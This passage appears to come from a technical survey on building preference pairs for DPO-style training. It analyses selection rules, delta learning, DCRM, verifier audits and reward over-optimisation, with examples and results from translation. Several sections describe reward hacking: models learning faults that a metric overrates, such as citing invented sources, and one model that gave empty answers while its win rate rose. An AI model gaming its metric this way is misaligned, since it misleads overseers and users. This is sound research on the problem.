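If shared parameters can carry probability to outputs outside the pairs, it is worth asking which half of a pair does more to steer it. Pan and colleagues argue for the winner. Suppose the winner and loser are independent draws, let π_w(y | x) be how often output y appears as a winner and π_l(y | x) how often it appears as a loser. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

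$$
\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).
$$

With β = 1 and losers sampled from the reference model, the formula gives the distribution of the winners. Pan and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a trained model to produce outputs much better than the winners in its data.

At the values of β used in practice, though, the formula predicts that the trained model would outscore its own winners, at least on the metric. Suppose the winner is the best of five candidates and the loser is a fresh random sample, whatever it scores. An output that outscores a share u of the model's outputs is 5u⁴ times as common among winners as among losers. With β = 0.1, the formula raises this ratio to the tenth power, and the result is proportional to u⁴⁰, which is the distribution of best-of-41 sampling.

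No real training run reaches the exact minimum of the loss. In ordinary pipelines a minimum may not exist, because the winner always scores higher than the loser on the metric, so the loss can keep falling as the model moves probability to the highest-scoring outputs. How much probability it moves depends on β and on when the developer stops training.

The argument that losers matter less has two parts. First, if two sets of losers differ only in text unlike any winner, they give nearly the same ratio wherever winners are common. Second, if losers are random samples from the current model, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero. For small β, DPO then amounts to fine-tuning on the winners with a pull towards the reference model. The second part doesn't apply to extreme selection, which chooses losers by their score.

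Besides varying winners and losers separately, Pan and colleagues raised the quality of both outputs while keeping the gap between them constant, which also improved the model. They cite an earlier comparison by Khaki and colleagues (2024), which found that pairing the best of k answers with the worst gave about the same performance across several tasks as pairing it with another answer chosen at random.

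They also state, as a theorem, that the probability of a good output doesn't change if that output is absent from the data. This is nearly true when every output has its own logit, as in the first toy example, where the third answer's probability moved by a tenth of a point. It fails badly when outputs share parameters, as the bullet-point example shows. Their advice to make sure the candidates include good outputs doesn't depend on this claim.

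### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues (2025) propose the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a stronger model can still learn from a weak winner if the loser is weaker still. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the winners' quality sets a ceiling on what the model can learn. In their method, the larger of two related models generates every winner and the smaller generates every loser, so the developer needs no judge. The hypothesis is plausible because the formula above contains the ratio of winners to losers, which can point in a useful direction even when both outputs are poor.

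Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this with several model pairs in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They kept the prompts of an existing preference data set, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and generated new answers from one pair at a time. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Other trained models showed a similar difference, whichever pair supplied the answers.

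The explanation is that the two generators differ in more than quality. Let f be some irrelevant feature, such as the use of headings, which appears in a share p_c of the winners and p_r of the losers. Someone who guessed the winner from that feature alone would be right with probability

$$
\mathrm{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r| .
$$

If the larger model's answer always wins, and the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller in 30%, headings alone identify the winner 75% of the time, counting random guesses when both answers or neither have headings. Training on more pairs of the same kind only reinforces the association between headings and winning.

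Such shortcuts were easy to find. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote a longer answer than the 0.6-billion-parameter one for 82% of prompts. The OLMo 2 pairs barely differed in length, but formatting distinguished winners from losers. On maths problems, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features reached an AUC of 83% on one pair and 100% on another. (AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random winner above a random loser, so guessing gives 50%.) During training, the models separated winners from losers much more accurately on single-pair data than on the original data, with no matching gain on benchmarks.

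Curci and colleagues then drew answers from nine models, still without a judge. The average gain rose for three of the four models they trained, in the best case from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The fourth did not benefit, and all four remained well below the results with the original data.

This is good evidence against using one fixed pair of generators. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can learn from a quality gap between weak outputs, because the judged data differed in both its answers and its labels. Olmo 3 reports that data made with this heuristic usefully complemented judged data, so the hypothesis may well hold where irrelevant differences are small.

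Sampling both outputs from one model removes the generator shortcut, since p_c and p_r are equal before selection. Selection can still make them differ for any feature that correlates with a high score.

### DCRM: useful difference per unit of distance

A wide score gap says nothing about how many other differences come with it. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a measure that counts both. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

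$$
\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}.
$$

Here r_Δ is the score gap under a reward model, and e_Δ is the edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one output into the other. p_Δ is the difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator is a proxy for the wanted difference between the outputs, and the denominator is a proxy for their total difference.

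Suppose one pair has a score gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 40. Its DCRM is about 0.000023. A second pair has a score gap of 0.03, an edit distance of 150 and a log-probability difference of 10. Its DCRM is about twice as high, at 0.000047. Extreme selection would choose the first pair. Best-of-N² pairing, which Huang and Goyal recommend, compares the DCRM of all possible pairs in the pool and would choose the second, whose preferred output need not be the top scorer in the pool.

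They compared data sets built from UltraFeedback prompts. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent:

| Training pairs | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.57 | 14.15 |
| Extreme pairs from the model's own outputs | 22.36 | 22.80 |
| Extreme pairs from Gemma 2 outputs | 15.89 | 24.57 |
| Extreme pairs from Mistral outputs | 15.49 | 19.43 |
| One Gemma 2 and one Mistral output, ordered by reward model | 14.13 | 20.01 |
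| The same two outputs, Gemma 2 always the winner | 13.26 | 10.31 |

The last row is close to the single-pair recipe that Curci and colleagues tested, which left the smaller model worse than before training. Huang and Goyal found consistent style differences between the two sources, such as more emojis in the winners, and the trained models learned these differences.

Across a larger group of data sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the score gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. Closeness therefore predicted the improvement slightly better than the gap did, and DCRM, which combines the two, predicted it best, though only moderately well. Some of the correlation may arise because the data sets also differed in which model wrote the outputs, and a model's own outputs tend to be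 both close together and good training material.

Best-of-N² pairing is a better test because it keeps the same pool and changes only the pairs. With Llama 3.2's own outputs, it cut the average edit distance from 434 to 356 and nearly halved the log-probability difference, while the score gap shrank by 15%. Huang and Goyal report that training on these pairs gave better results than training on the original pairs in every setting.

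One weakness of the rule is that it doesn't adjust edit distance for length. Two short answers can't be many edits apart, so the rule will tend to favour short candidates whether or not they differ in fewer irrelevant ways. Also, r_Δ comes from a reward model, so any bias the model has towards long or well-formatted answers enters the numerator and counts as wanted difference.

### A rule that picks good outputs can build poor pairs

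DCRM treats the wanted difference as one number, but when a task has two requirements, a pair can show one clearly and hide the other. One example is the task on which Cieślak and Łubiński compared a plain sum with a hard gate. Their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model designs bodies for small rocket engines. Each design must be feasible, meaning that it can be printed and fits the available space, and its mass must be close to a given budget.

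Each rule ranked 16 candidates for each of 1,000 design requests, and the top four were paired with the bottom four. One family of rules adds the mass score to the feasibility score multiplied by a weight, w. Another rule, the hard gate, first penalises any design that is probably infeasible, then ranks by mass. The training recipe was otherwise the same, with three runs per rule.

The main measure, Answer@16, imitates how someone would use the model. The model generates 16 designs for each of 1,000 test requests. A fixed selector discards those that look infeasible and, from the rest, picks the one whose predicted mass is closest to the budget. Answer@16 is the share of requests for which an exact solver confirms that the chosen design meets both requirements.

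| Rule for ranking candidates | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Success of a single sample | Answer@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (w = 1) | 0.64 | 0.11 | 13.4% | 0.596 |
| Sum with w = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 31.2% | 0.770 |
| Sum with w = 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 25.8% | 0.571 |
| Mass score only (w = 0) | 0.03 | 0.84 | 19.0% | 0.519 |
| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 31.1% | 0.758 |

The feasibility contrast is the share of winners that are feasible minus the share of losers that are. The mass contrast is how much closer the winners are to the budget than the losers, on a logarithmic scale.

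Cieślak and Łubiński tested 13 weights for picking the single best candidate and found that w = 0.005 worked best. On separate requests, its pick succeeded 23.8% of the time, compared with 13.4% for w = 0.1. Yet the pairs built with w = 0.1 produced a much better model. Picking depends only on which candidate ranks first, but a pair also depends on which ranks last. At w = 0.005, feasibility hardly affects the ranking, so feasible designs are nearly as common among the losers as among the winners, and the model learns little about feasibility from them.

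Feasibility scores varied about ten times as much as mass scores, so the plain sum ranked outputs mostly by feasibility. Multiplying the feasibility score by 0.1 gave the two scores about equal influence. The resulting model was statistically indistinguishable from the gated one, although only 15% of the pairs were the same. Cieślak and Łubiński had expected it to recover only part of the gate's advantage. A follow-up with a 7-billion-parameter model had a similar result, with 0.565 for the rebalanced sum and 0.562 for the gate.

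Balancing the contrasts did not work everywhere. On a second task, designing software that detects heartbeats in ECG recordings, the weight came from a similar balancing rule that used only the automatic scores. With this weight, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reached an Answer@16 between 0.51 and 0.54, compared with about 0.7 for the gate. The trained model wrote nearly the same program for every request, and that program happened to meet 51% of them. On this task, the weight that was best for picking also produced pairs as good as the gate's. Neither a rule's success at picking nor the balance of its contrasts reliably predicted the result, so a developer would have to try the pairs out.

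The pairs also do not protect a property that the scores leave out. Neither score measured whether an engine would survive being fired, and only 40% of feasible designs from the gated 1.5-billion-parameter model would. Adding that check to the gate raised survival to 55% but lowered Answer@16 on the original two requirements from 0.76 to 0.69.

### The audit that gets worse as the model improves

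The title *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* refers to what happens when a developer checks the metric afterwards. ("Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model in training.) Suppose one part of the metric scores only feasibility, and the developer tests it on the newest outputs by asking how well it separates successful designs from failed ones. Let q be the share of failures that are already feasible and fail only on mass. The AUC of the feasibility score is then

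$$
\mathrm{AUC}=(1-q)\,A_{\text{own}}+q\,A_{\text{cross}},
$$

where A_own is its AUC for successes against infeasible designs, and A_cross its AUC for successes against feasible designs of the wrong mass. A perfect feasibility checker has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is ½, because it gives every feasible design the same score, so its overall AUC is 1 − q/2.

As the model learns to make feasible designs, nearly all the remaining failures are due to mass, and q approaches 1. In an early run, training raised the single-sample success rate from 2.6% to 9.5%, while the AUC of the feasibility score fell from 0.80 to 0.51. The score still separated feasible from infeasible designs almost perfectly, and even an exact checker's AUC would have dropped from 0.83 to about 0.52 on the same kind of test.

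A developer who saw that fall might retrain the scorer on fresh outputs, but this can make the scorer worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tried it on the ECG task, with a scorer that checked limits on memory, processing and delay. Retraining it to predict overall success lowered its AUC for checking those limits, measured on the original model's outputs, by about 0.1 for small neural networks and by more than 0.4 for decision trees. Selectors that relied on the retrained scorers chose programs that broke the limits 1 to 6 percentage points more often.

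Even with correct labels for the limits themselves, the AUC fell by 0.235 in one of four settings, because the improved model's outputs contained so few violations to learn from. Mixing in outputs from the original model, including failures, brought it back to 1.000 in all four. These scorers were small, and nobody retrained a language model as judge, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The arithmetic of q applies to any pipeline that renews its pairs each round and tests one part of its metric against overall success. In such a pipeline, a falling AUC may only mean that the model has learned that part of the task.

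## How selection favours the metric's errors

A candidate can reach the top of the pool because it is good or because the metric overrates it, and usually both are true. Selecting by score therefore selects for the metric's errors as well as for quality. The harm depends mostly on what kind of errors the metric makes.

### Why quality rises more slowly than the score

If quality and error in s = q + e are independent and normally distributed, a winner's expected lead in quality is its lead in score multiplied by ρ, quality's share of the score's variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes the same rule. When quality and error are equally variable, half of the lead is real. On average, that is 0.58σ of the 1.16σ lead for the best of five candidates, and 1.37σ of 2.75σ for the best of 200. A developer who relies on the metric will expect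 twice the improvement that users get. But the real improvement still more than doubles between 5 candidates and 200, so a metric that rises faster than human ratings does not prove over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality. Quality fell in their experiments, so the fall must have had a cause that these assumptions leave out.

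### Heavy-tailed errors

The metric may occasionally be wrong by a huge amount. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal curve but produces far more extreme values. Outputs that score 3 points above average are then 1.0 better than average in quality, while those that score 6 and 10 points above are only 0.7 and 0.4 better. Scores of 3, 6 and 10 above average are typical top scores for pools of about 15, 130 and 600 candidates, so once a pool is large, sampling more candidates makes the top-scoring output worse on average.

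A very high score requires either excellent quality or an enormous error in the metric, and the error is more likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of outputs above a score threshold falls back to average as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

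They also show that a KL penalty does not rule this out. A model can raise the probability of scoring above some high value t to about c/t, which adds roughly c to its average score. As t grows, the KL divergence this requires shrinks to zero, because with heavy tails such scores were not very rare to begin with. The model then has an excellent average score but writes almost exactly as it did before. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets quality keep rising.

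Real reward models seem to be on the safer side of this line. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. A model that used the best one they found in 1% of its answers would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13, three times the bound for best-of-200. They are less sure that error is independent of quality, and in practice it probably isn't.

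Heavy tails also matter less for preference pairs than for reinforcement learning. An output with an absurd score of 1,000 can dominate an average reward, but in a pair it counts the same as any other winner. A metric with a fixed range, such as a grade from 1 to 10, can't have heavy tails.

### A fault in 2% of outputs

A fault that raises the score but lowers quality is more worrying. Suppose a judge model gives its highest grades to answers that quote an official-looking source, 2% of the generating model's outputs quote a source that doesn't exist, and these outputs always outscore the rest. The top scorer of n candidates then has the fault whenever at least one candidate does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

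| Rule | Faulty winners, n = 5 | n = 50 | n = 200 | Faulty losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best selection, random loser | 10% | 64% | 98% | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.5% |
| Mean selection, loser nearest μ | 10% | 64% | 98% | almost none |
| Extreme selection | 10% | 64% | 98% | almost none |
| Median split | 5% | 4% | 4% | almost none |

With the top scorer as winner, pool size matters far more than the choice of loser. At n = 5, the fault is already about 100 times as common among best selection's winners as among its losers. Guessing that the output with the fault won, and choosing at random when both or neither had it, would be right 55% of the time at n = 5, 81% at n = 50 and 98% at n = 200. An output without the fault never beats one with it, so training on these pairs consistently favours the fault.

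The choice of loser also affects what the model learns. Suppose a pool has four honest answers, scored 0.81, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66, and a faulty one that cites an invented source, scored 1.00. Extreme selection pairs the faulty answer with the one at 0.66. Mean selection is worse, because the faulty score raises the mean to 0.78 and the answer closest to that mean, at 0.81, becomes the loser. The model then learns to prefer an invented source to the best honest answer in the pool.

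A median split limits the damage because it draws winners from the whole upper half. In a pool of 200, about four of the hundred possible winners have the fault, and a larger pool does not change that proportion. Taking the winner from near μ + 2σ, as Xiao and colleagues did in some of their experiments, would nearly always pick an output without the fault, since the faulty 2% lie above that point. They found that winners from near μ + 2σ worked about as well as the maximum when the loser was well chosen. Either their reward model had no common fault of this kind, or the judge that evaluated the models had the same fault.

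Averaging repeated scores of the same output does not correct the metric's error, because the error is systematic rather than random. Minimum Bayes risk scoring, which rates each candidate by its average similarity to the others, should help, but only while the fault is rare enough that a candidate with it differs from the rest.

Suppose honest outputs follow the half-quality, half-error model, and a faulty output is on average 1σ worse than a typical honest one, where σ is the spread of honest scores. The winner's expected quality rises to 0.46σ above the honest average at n = 8. It then falls back to that average at about n = 36 and to 0.96σ below it at n = 200, even though the winner's expected score rises throughout.

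Several assumptions produce this result:

- **The fault's frequency.** Faulty winners become common when n approaches one over the fault's rate, here 50. A fault in one output per 5,000 would reach only 4% of winners even at n = 200.
- **How much the metric overrates it.** If the fault added only 1σ to an otherwise ordinary score, it would appear in 5% of winners at n = 5 and 18% at n = 200.
- **Where it occurs.** If 2% of prompts always produced the fault and the rest never did, winners and losers would carry it equally often, and the pairs would teach nothing about it.
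- **Whether it does harm.** A habit that the metric overrates but readers don't mind wastes some training without making the model worse.

### Further rounds with the same metric

When a developer repeats the process with new samples and the same metric, the judge still gives higher scores to outputs with invented sources, and the model now invents them more often.

If each round taught the model to reproduce the winners of best-of-5 exactly, the share of faulty outputs would rise from 2% to 10%, 40% and 92% over three rounds, the same as in a single round of best-of-125. A developer who chooses five candidates to be cautious is therefore applying much more selection than it seems. DPO does not copy the winners' distribution, so the real growth could be slower or faster.

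The fault stops becoming more common only when nearly all candidates have it, because it then no longer separates winners from losers. Training on the pairs does nothing to remove it at that point either. *AIPO* found that a bias towards length can build up in the same way.

Updating the metric between rounds can reduce over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels for the latest model's outputs. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels in place of humans, and the reward models trained on them had at most 160 million parameters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and keeping the labels from all earlier rounds helped a great deal. Gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation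 remained after four in every design.

Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the original model was reliable, while models carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Iterative DPO usually carries the model over and keeps the metric fixed, so it lacks both safeguards. The comparison with iterative DPO is indirect because the study used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a small model with 410 million parameters.

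### Scaling laws

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the rise and fall of quality systematically. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

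Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

$$
R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).
$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A large a means a steep early gain, and b governs the later decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this form using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it held when they tested it on pools of up to 60,000.

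Proxies that were larger or trained on more data gave better gold scores. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but over-optimised by about the same amount.

In their interpretation, ordinary noise makes *a* smaller than the slope of the proxy's own score, the same effect that halved the gain earlier. They attribute *b* mostly to the proxy's mistakes on outputs unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps.

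Their formula also predicts a gain from fresh labels. If k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, cover the same total distance d, and a and b stay constant, the final score rises by b d log k. New reward models therefore counter the decline but not the loss from noise. The formula predicts no such gain when the metric is fixed.

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it was less obvious that it would follow a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO uses a squared error to target a fixed margin between winner and loser, while SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 judged the trained models' summaries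 against those in the data set.

For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate fell almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well as their curve.

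Models that moved far from the reference model often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The decline began before any pair was repeated, so memorising repeated examples can't explain it. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate well.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how loosely the pairs constrain the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one pair in which A beats B and another in which B beats A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is the same for A and B. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the trained model can reach this minimum by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving both almost none and putting nearly all of it on C, which appears in no pair. Real data sets omit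 nearly all possible answers, so many very different models can fit the pairs equally well.

These pairs came from an existing preference data set, and no metric had selected them. The study so far shows only that DPO can over-optimise even when its labels contain no metric errors. It can't show how much a biased metric would worsen the problem.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, asks how far optimisation can usefully go given the amount of preference data behind the metric. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the metric, K the KL divergence allowed, σ_q the standard deviation of true quality, and p the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. If quality is normally distributed, no method can raise expected quality by more than

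$$
\sigma_q\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .
$$

The K term is the same √(2 log n) limit on the top score, with K in place of log n. The M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. The labels give no information about the other outputs, so a developer can do no better than find the best relevant output among those 2M. Allowing more divergence than log(1 + 2pM) therefore adds no useful selection and gives the metric's errors more scope to affect the result, although the formula itself predicts that gains level off rather than fall.

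The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is ignored, doubling the ceiling requires raising that number to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. How soon a developer reaches the ceiling depends on p, which is theoretical and hard to measure. If one output in 10,000 were relevant to a new prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support a KL divergence of about 4.1, just under the 4.30 bound for best-of-200.

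The experiments trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, the best gold score over all pool sizes up to 8,192 grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve had an R² of 0.992, against 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The results are strong evidence of slow growth, but only moderate evidence for that exact curve. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels. However, the experiments did not train a language model, and they found the best pool size using the gold score, which a developer doesn't have.

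When a metric is used to build the pairs, M counts the human judgements the metric is based on, not the pairs it labels. A developer who labels ten times as many pairs with the same reward model learns more precisely which outputs that model scores highly, but does not raise the ceiling on quality.

### Does DPO escape the problem?

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that reward over-optimisation doesn't arise in DPO. In reinforcement learning, the model explores, produces text unlike the reward model's training data, and receives scores that are too high. In their PPO runs, the reward model ordered pairs correctly 72–76% of the time when the new output resembled its training data and 58–62% when it did not. DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new text during training. Dai and colleagues accept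 that DPO has its own over-optimisation problem, but describe it as overfitting to the training pairs.

Their experiment somewhat supports the argument. A DPO model beat its starting model in 66% of comparisons and a standard PPO model in 62%, but it won only 26% against their own method, a form of PPO that discourages text unlike the reward model's training data. The standard PPO model had no KL penalty and over-optimised badly, so DPO's win over it is little evidence of whether DPO is safe.

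The argument holds for one fixed batch of pairs. The metric can't reward an exploit that the model discovers halfway through training, because nobody scores the new outputs. This protects against very rare faults. With 60,000 prompts and five candidates each, a fault that occurs once in a million outputs will probably not appear in the data, whereas reinforcement learning might reach it by gradually increasing the score.

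Training without querying the metric does not protect against faults already in the pool. When a metric chooses the pairs, its errors enter the labels before training begins. In the example of the invented sources, 64% of the winners from pools of 50 are faulty. The preference for invented sources also carries over to new prompts, so this is not ordinary overfitting. Yang and colleagues' low-β translation models appear to be a real instance of the problem.

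DPO can also make a fault worse than it is in any of the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that log-ratios tracked output length more closely in weaker models, which suggests that these models extend simple features of the data into new text. For example, if the winning outputs each quote one invented source, the loss does not prevent the trained model from quoting three.

The protection also weakens when the developer repeats the process. In each new round, the metric scores the model's latest outputs, and a pipeline that builds new pairs at every training step queries the metric about as often as reinforcement learning does. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used such a pipeline, and one of its models learned to give empty answers while its win rate rose.

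## Measured over-optimisation, and studies that found none

Translation is a good field for measuring over-optimisation because researchers can score one output with several metrics that work in quite different ways. Yang and colleagues' low-β models are one example of over-optimisation. Other studies found milder harm or none, and differences in how they built their pairs may partly explain why.

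### Human references in the pool

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, trained ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, on about 20,000 sentences in ten language directions. They used extreme selection to build preference pairs from three candidates for each sentence: the model's own translation, one by GPT-4 and the human reference.

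Three metrics were used separately to choose the pairs. xCOMET-QE and CometKiwi are learned metrics that compare a translation with the source sentence, without a reference. chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference.

The training method was contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a relative of DPO with the loss

$$
\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)+\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right].
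$$

The first part is the DPO loss without the reference model. The second rewards a high probability for the winner, like the term that Pang and colleagues added. β was 0.1.

These results are for translation out of English on a standard test set. Metric-X, another learned metric, estimates errors, so lower scores are better. Neither Metric-X nor BLEU was used to choose the pairs.

| Pairs chosen by | Candidates | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | Metric-X | chrF | BLEU |
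|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 91.91 | 81.17 | 1.83 | 49.49 | 28.28 |
| xCOMET-QE | All three | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 | 25.63 |
| xCOMET-QE | No references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 1.78 | 50.67 | 28.55 |
| chrF | All three | 88.89 | 80.99 | 1.84 | 42.50 | 19.33 |
| chrF | No references | 90.83 | 79.37 | 2.00 | 51.11 | 28.32 |
| xCOMET-QE | 50 of the model's own samples | 92.69 | 82.91 | 1.69 | 49.02 | 27.74 |

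With all three candidates, pairs chosen by xCOMET-QE raised xCOMET-QE scores and lowered both overlap metrics, chrF and BLEU. The lower overlap scores look like a sign of over-optimisation, but the two held-out learned metrics improved. The fall in chrF and BLEU may only reflect rewording, though learned metrics tend to be trained on similar data and could share faults. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had no human judges, so it isn't clear whether readers would find these translations worse. The same method improved all five metrics for translation into English.

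Removing the references from the pool stopped chrF and BLEU from falling, but it also eliminated about two thirds of the gain in CometKiwi and most of the gain in Metric-X. The references had therefore caused much of the improvement as well as the fall.

xCOMET-QE gave the human references an average of 91.84, lower than the model's own translations (93.09) and GPT-4's (94.58). The references still won many pairs. A reference has a chrF of 100, because chrF compares it with itself, while the machine translations average about 60. The winners averaged 75.95 and the losers 78.48, which implies that the reference won roughly 40% of the pairs and lost 47%. Most pairs therefore set a human translation against a machine one, and the losers overlapped with the references slightly more than the winners did.

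When chrF chooses the pairs, the reference is always the preferred translation. Training on these pairs lowered chrF from 58.53 to 45.32 for translation into English, BLEU from 31.78 to 19.41 and xCOMET-QE from 87.80 to 78.51. This isn't over-optimisation by the definition used so far, because the score that chose the pairs fell along with the others. It resembles the failure that Curci and colleagues found with one fixed pair of generators. If every preferred translation is human and every rejected one is machine-generated, any feature typical of machine translation is enough to identify the rejected one, and the model learns to avoid its own way of writing.

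Without the references, training on pairs chosen by chrF raised chrF to 60.63 into English and 51.11 out of English. But out of English, all three learned metrics were worse than before training, and BLEU barely changed. This is closer to over-optimising chrF, although GPT-4's outputs must have been preferred in more of those pairs than the base model's, so GPT-4's style may have contributed.

A further experiment separates the metric from the source of the winners. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues made one source the winner every time and dropped any sentence where xCOMET-QE did not score it above another candidate. xCOMET-QE therefore agreed with every label. These are its scores after training:

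| Winner always from | Into English, CPO | Into English, winners only | Out of English, CPO | Out of English, winners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 81.95 | 88.04 | 86.97 | 92.35 |
| GPT-4 | 89.69 | 89.81 | 90.50 | 91.96 |
| The model itself | 87.94 | 88.17 | 91.75 | 91.94 |

Before training, the scores were 87.80 into English and 91.91 out of English. "Winners only" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same winners, without the losers. With human winners, CPO lowered scores on the same metric used to approve the pairs by almost six points into English and almost five out of English, while fine-tuning on the winners raised them slightly. The human translations were therefore harmless as examples to imitate, and the drop came from contrasting them with machine translations. The extra CPO term for the winner's probability didn't prevent it.

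### The same metric on the model's own samples

The last row of the first table comes from a pool with only one source. For each sentence, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations from the model and ranked them by xCOMET-QE. They then found where the model's default translation would fall in the ranking, and took the winner from a fixed number of places above it (say, ten) and the loser from a fixed number below (say, fifteen). If the list was too short in either direction, they took the top or bottom sample instead.

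They first set these distances to match the earlier data. The winners averaged 97.29 on xCOMET-QE and the losers 87.80, almost the same as with three sources (97.24 and 87.86). This is a good test because the metric, the average scores and the training method stay the same, and mainly the source of the candidates changes.

When all the candidates came from the model itself, xCOMET-QE rose nearly as much as before in translation out of English, but the loss in the overlap metrics was about three quarters to four fifths smaller. The drop in chrF was 0.47 points instead of 1.80, and the drop in BLEU was 0.54 instead of 2.65. On the following year's test set, chrF fell by 0.66 instead of 3.02. The remaining loss may be due to xCOMET-QE, CPO or harmless rewording.

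The metric may still have contributed to the rest of the fall. The larger fall required both human references in the pool and a metric that often ranked them last. A metric that ranked them differently might have led to a smaller fall, or a larger one, given what happened when the reference was always preferred. Selecting with CometKiwi from the same three-source pool lowered chrF out of English to 48.11, about as much as selecting with xCOMET-QE did. Replacing one learned metric with another therefore mattered much less than changing where the candidates came from.

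Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then varied the quality of winners and losers separately. Three levels of each gave nine data sets, all from the model's own 50 samples:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average xCOMET-QE of winners | 93.60 | 95.77 | 98.16 |
| Average xCOMET-QE of losers | 75.36 | 84.54 | 92.15 |

The highest winners paired with middle losers gave the best result. Results were worse with weak winners, with losers of very low or very high quality, and with very wide quality gaps between winner and loser. The average xCOMET-QE over all directions was just under 90 before training, about 91.2 with the best combination, and 90.9 with the highest winners and the lowest losers. Xiao and colleagues also found that moderately bad losers worked best, in a different task and with a different training loss.

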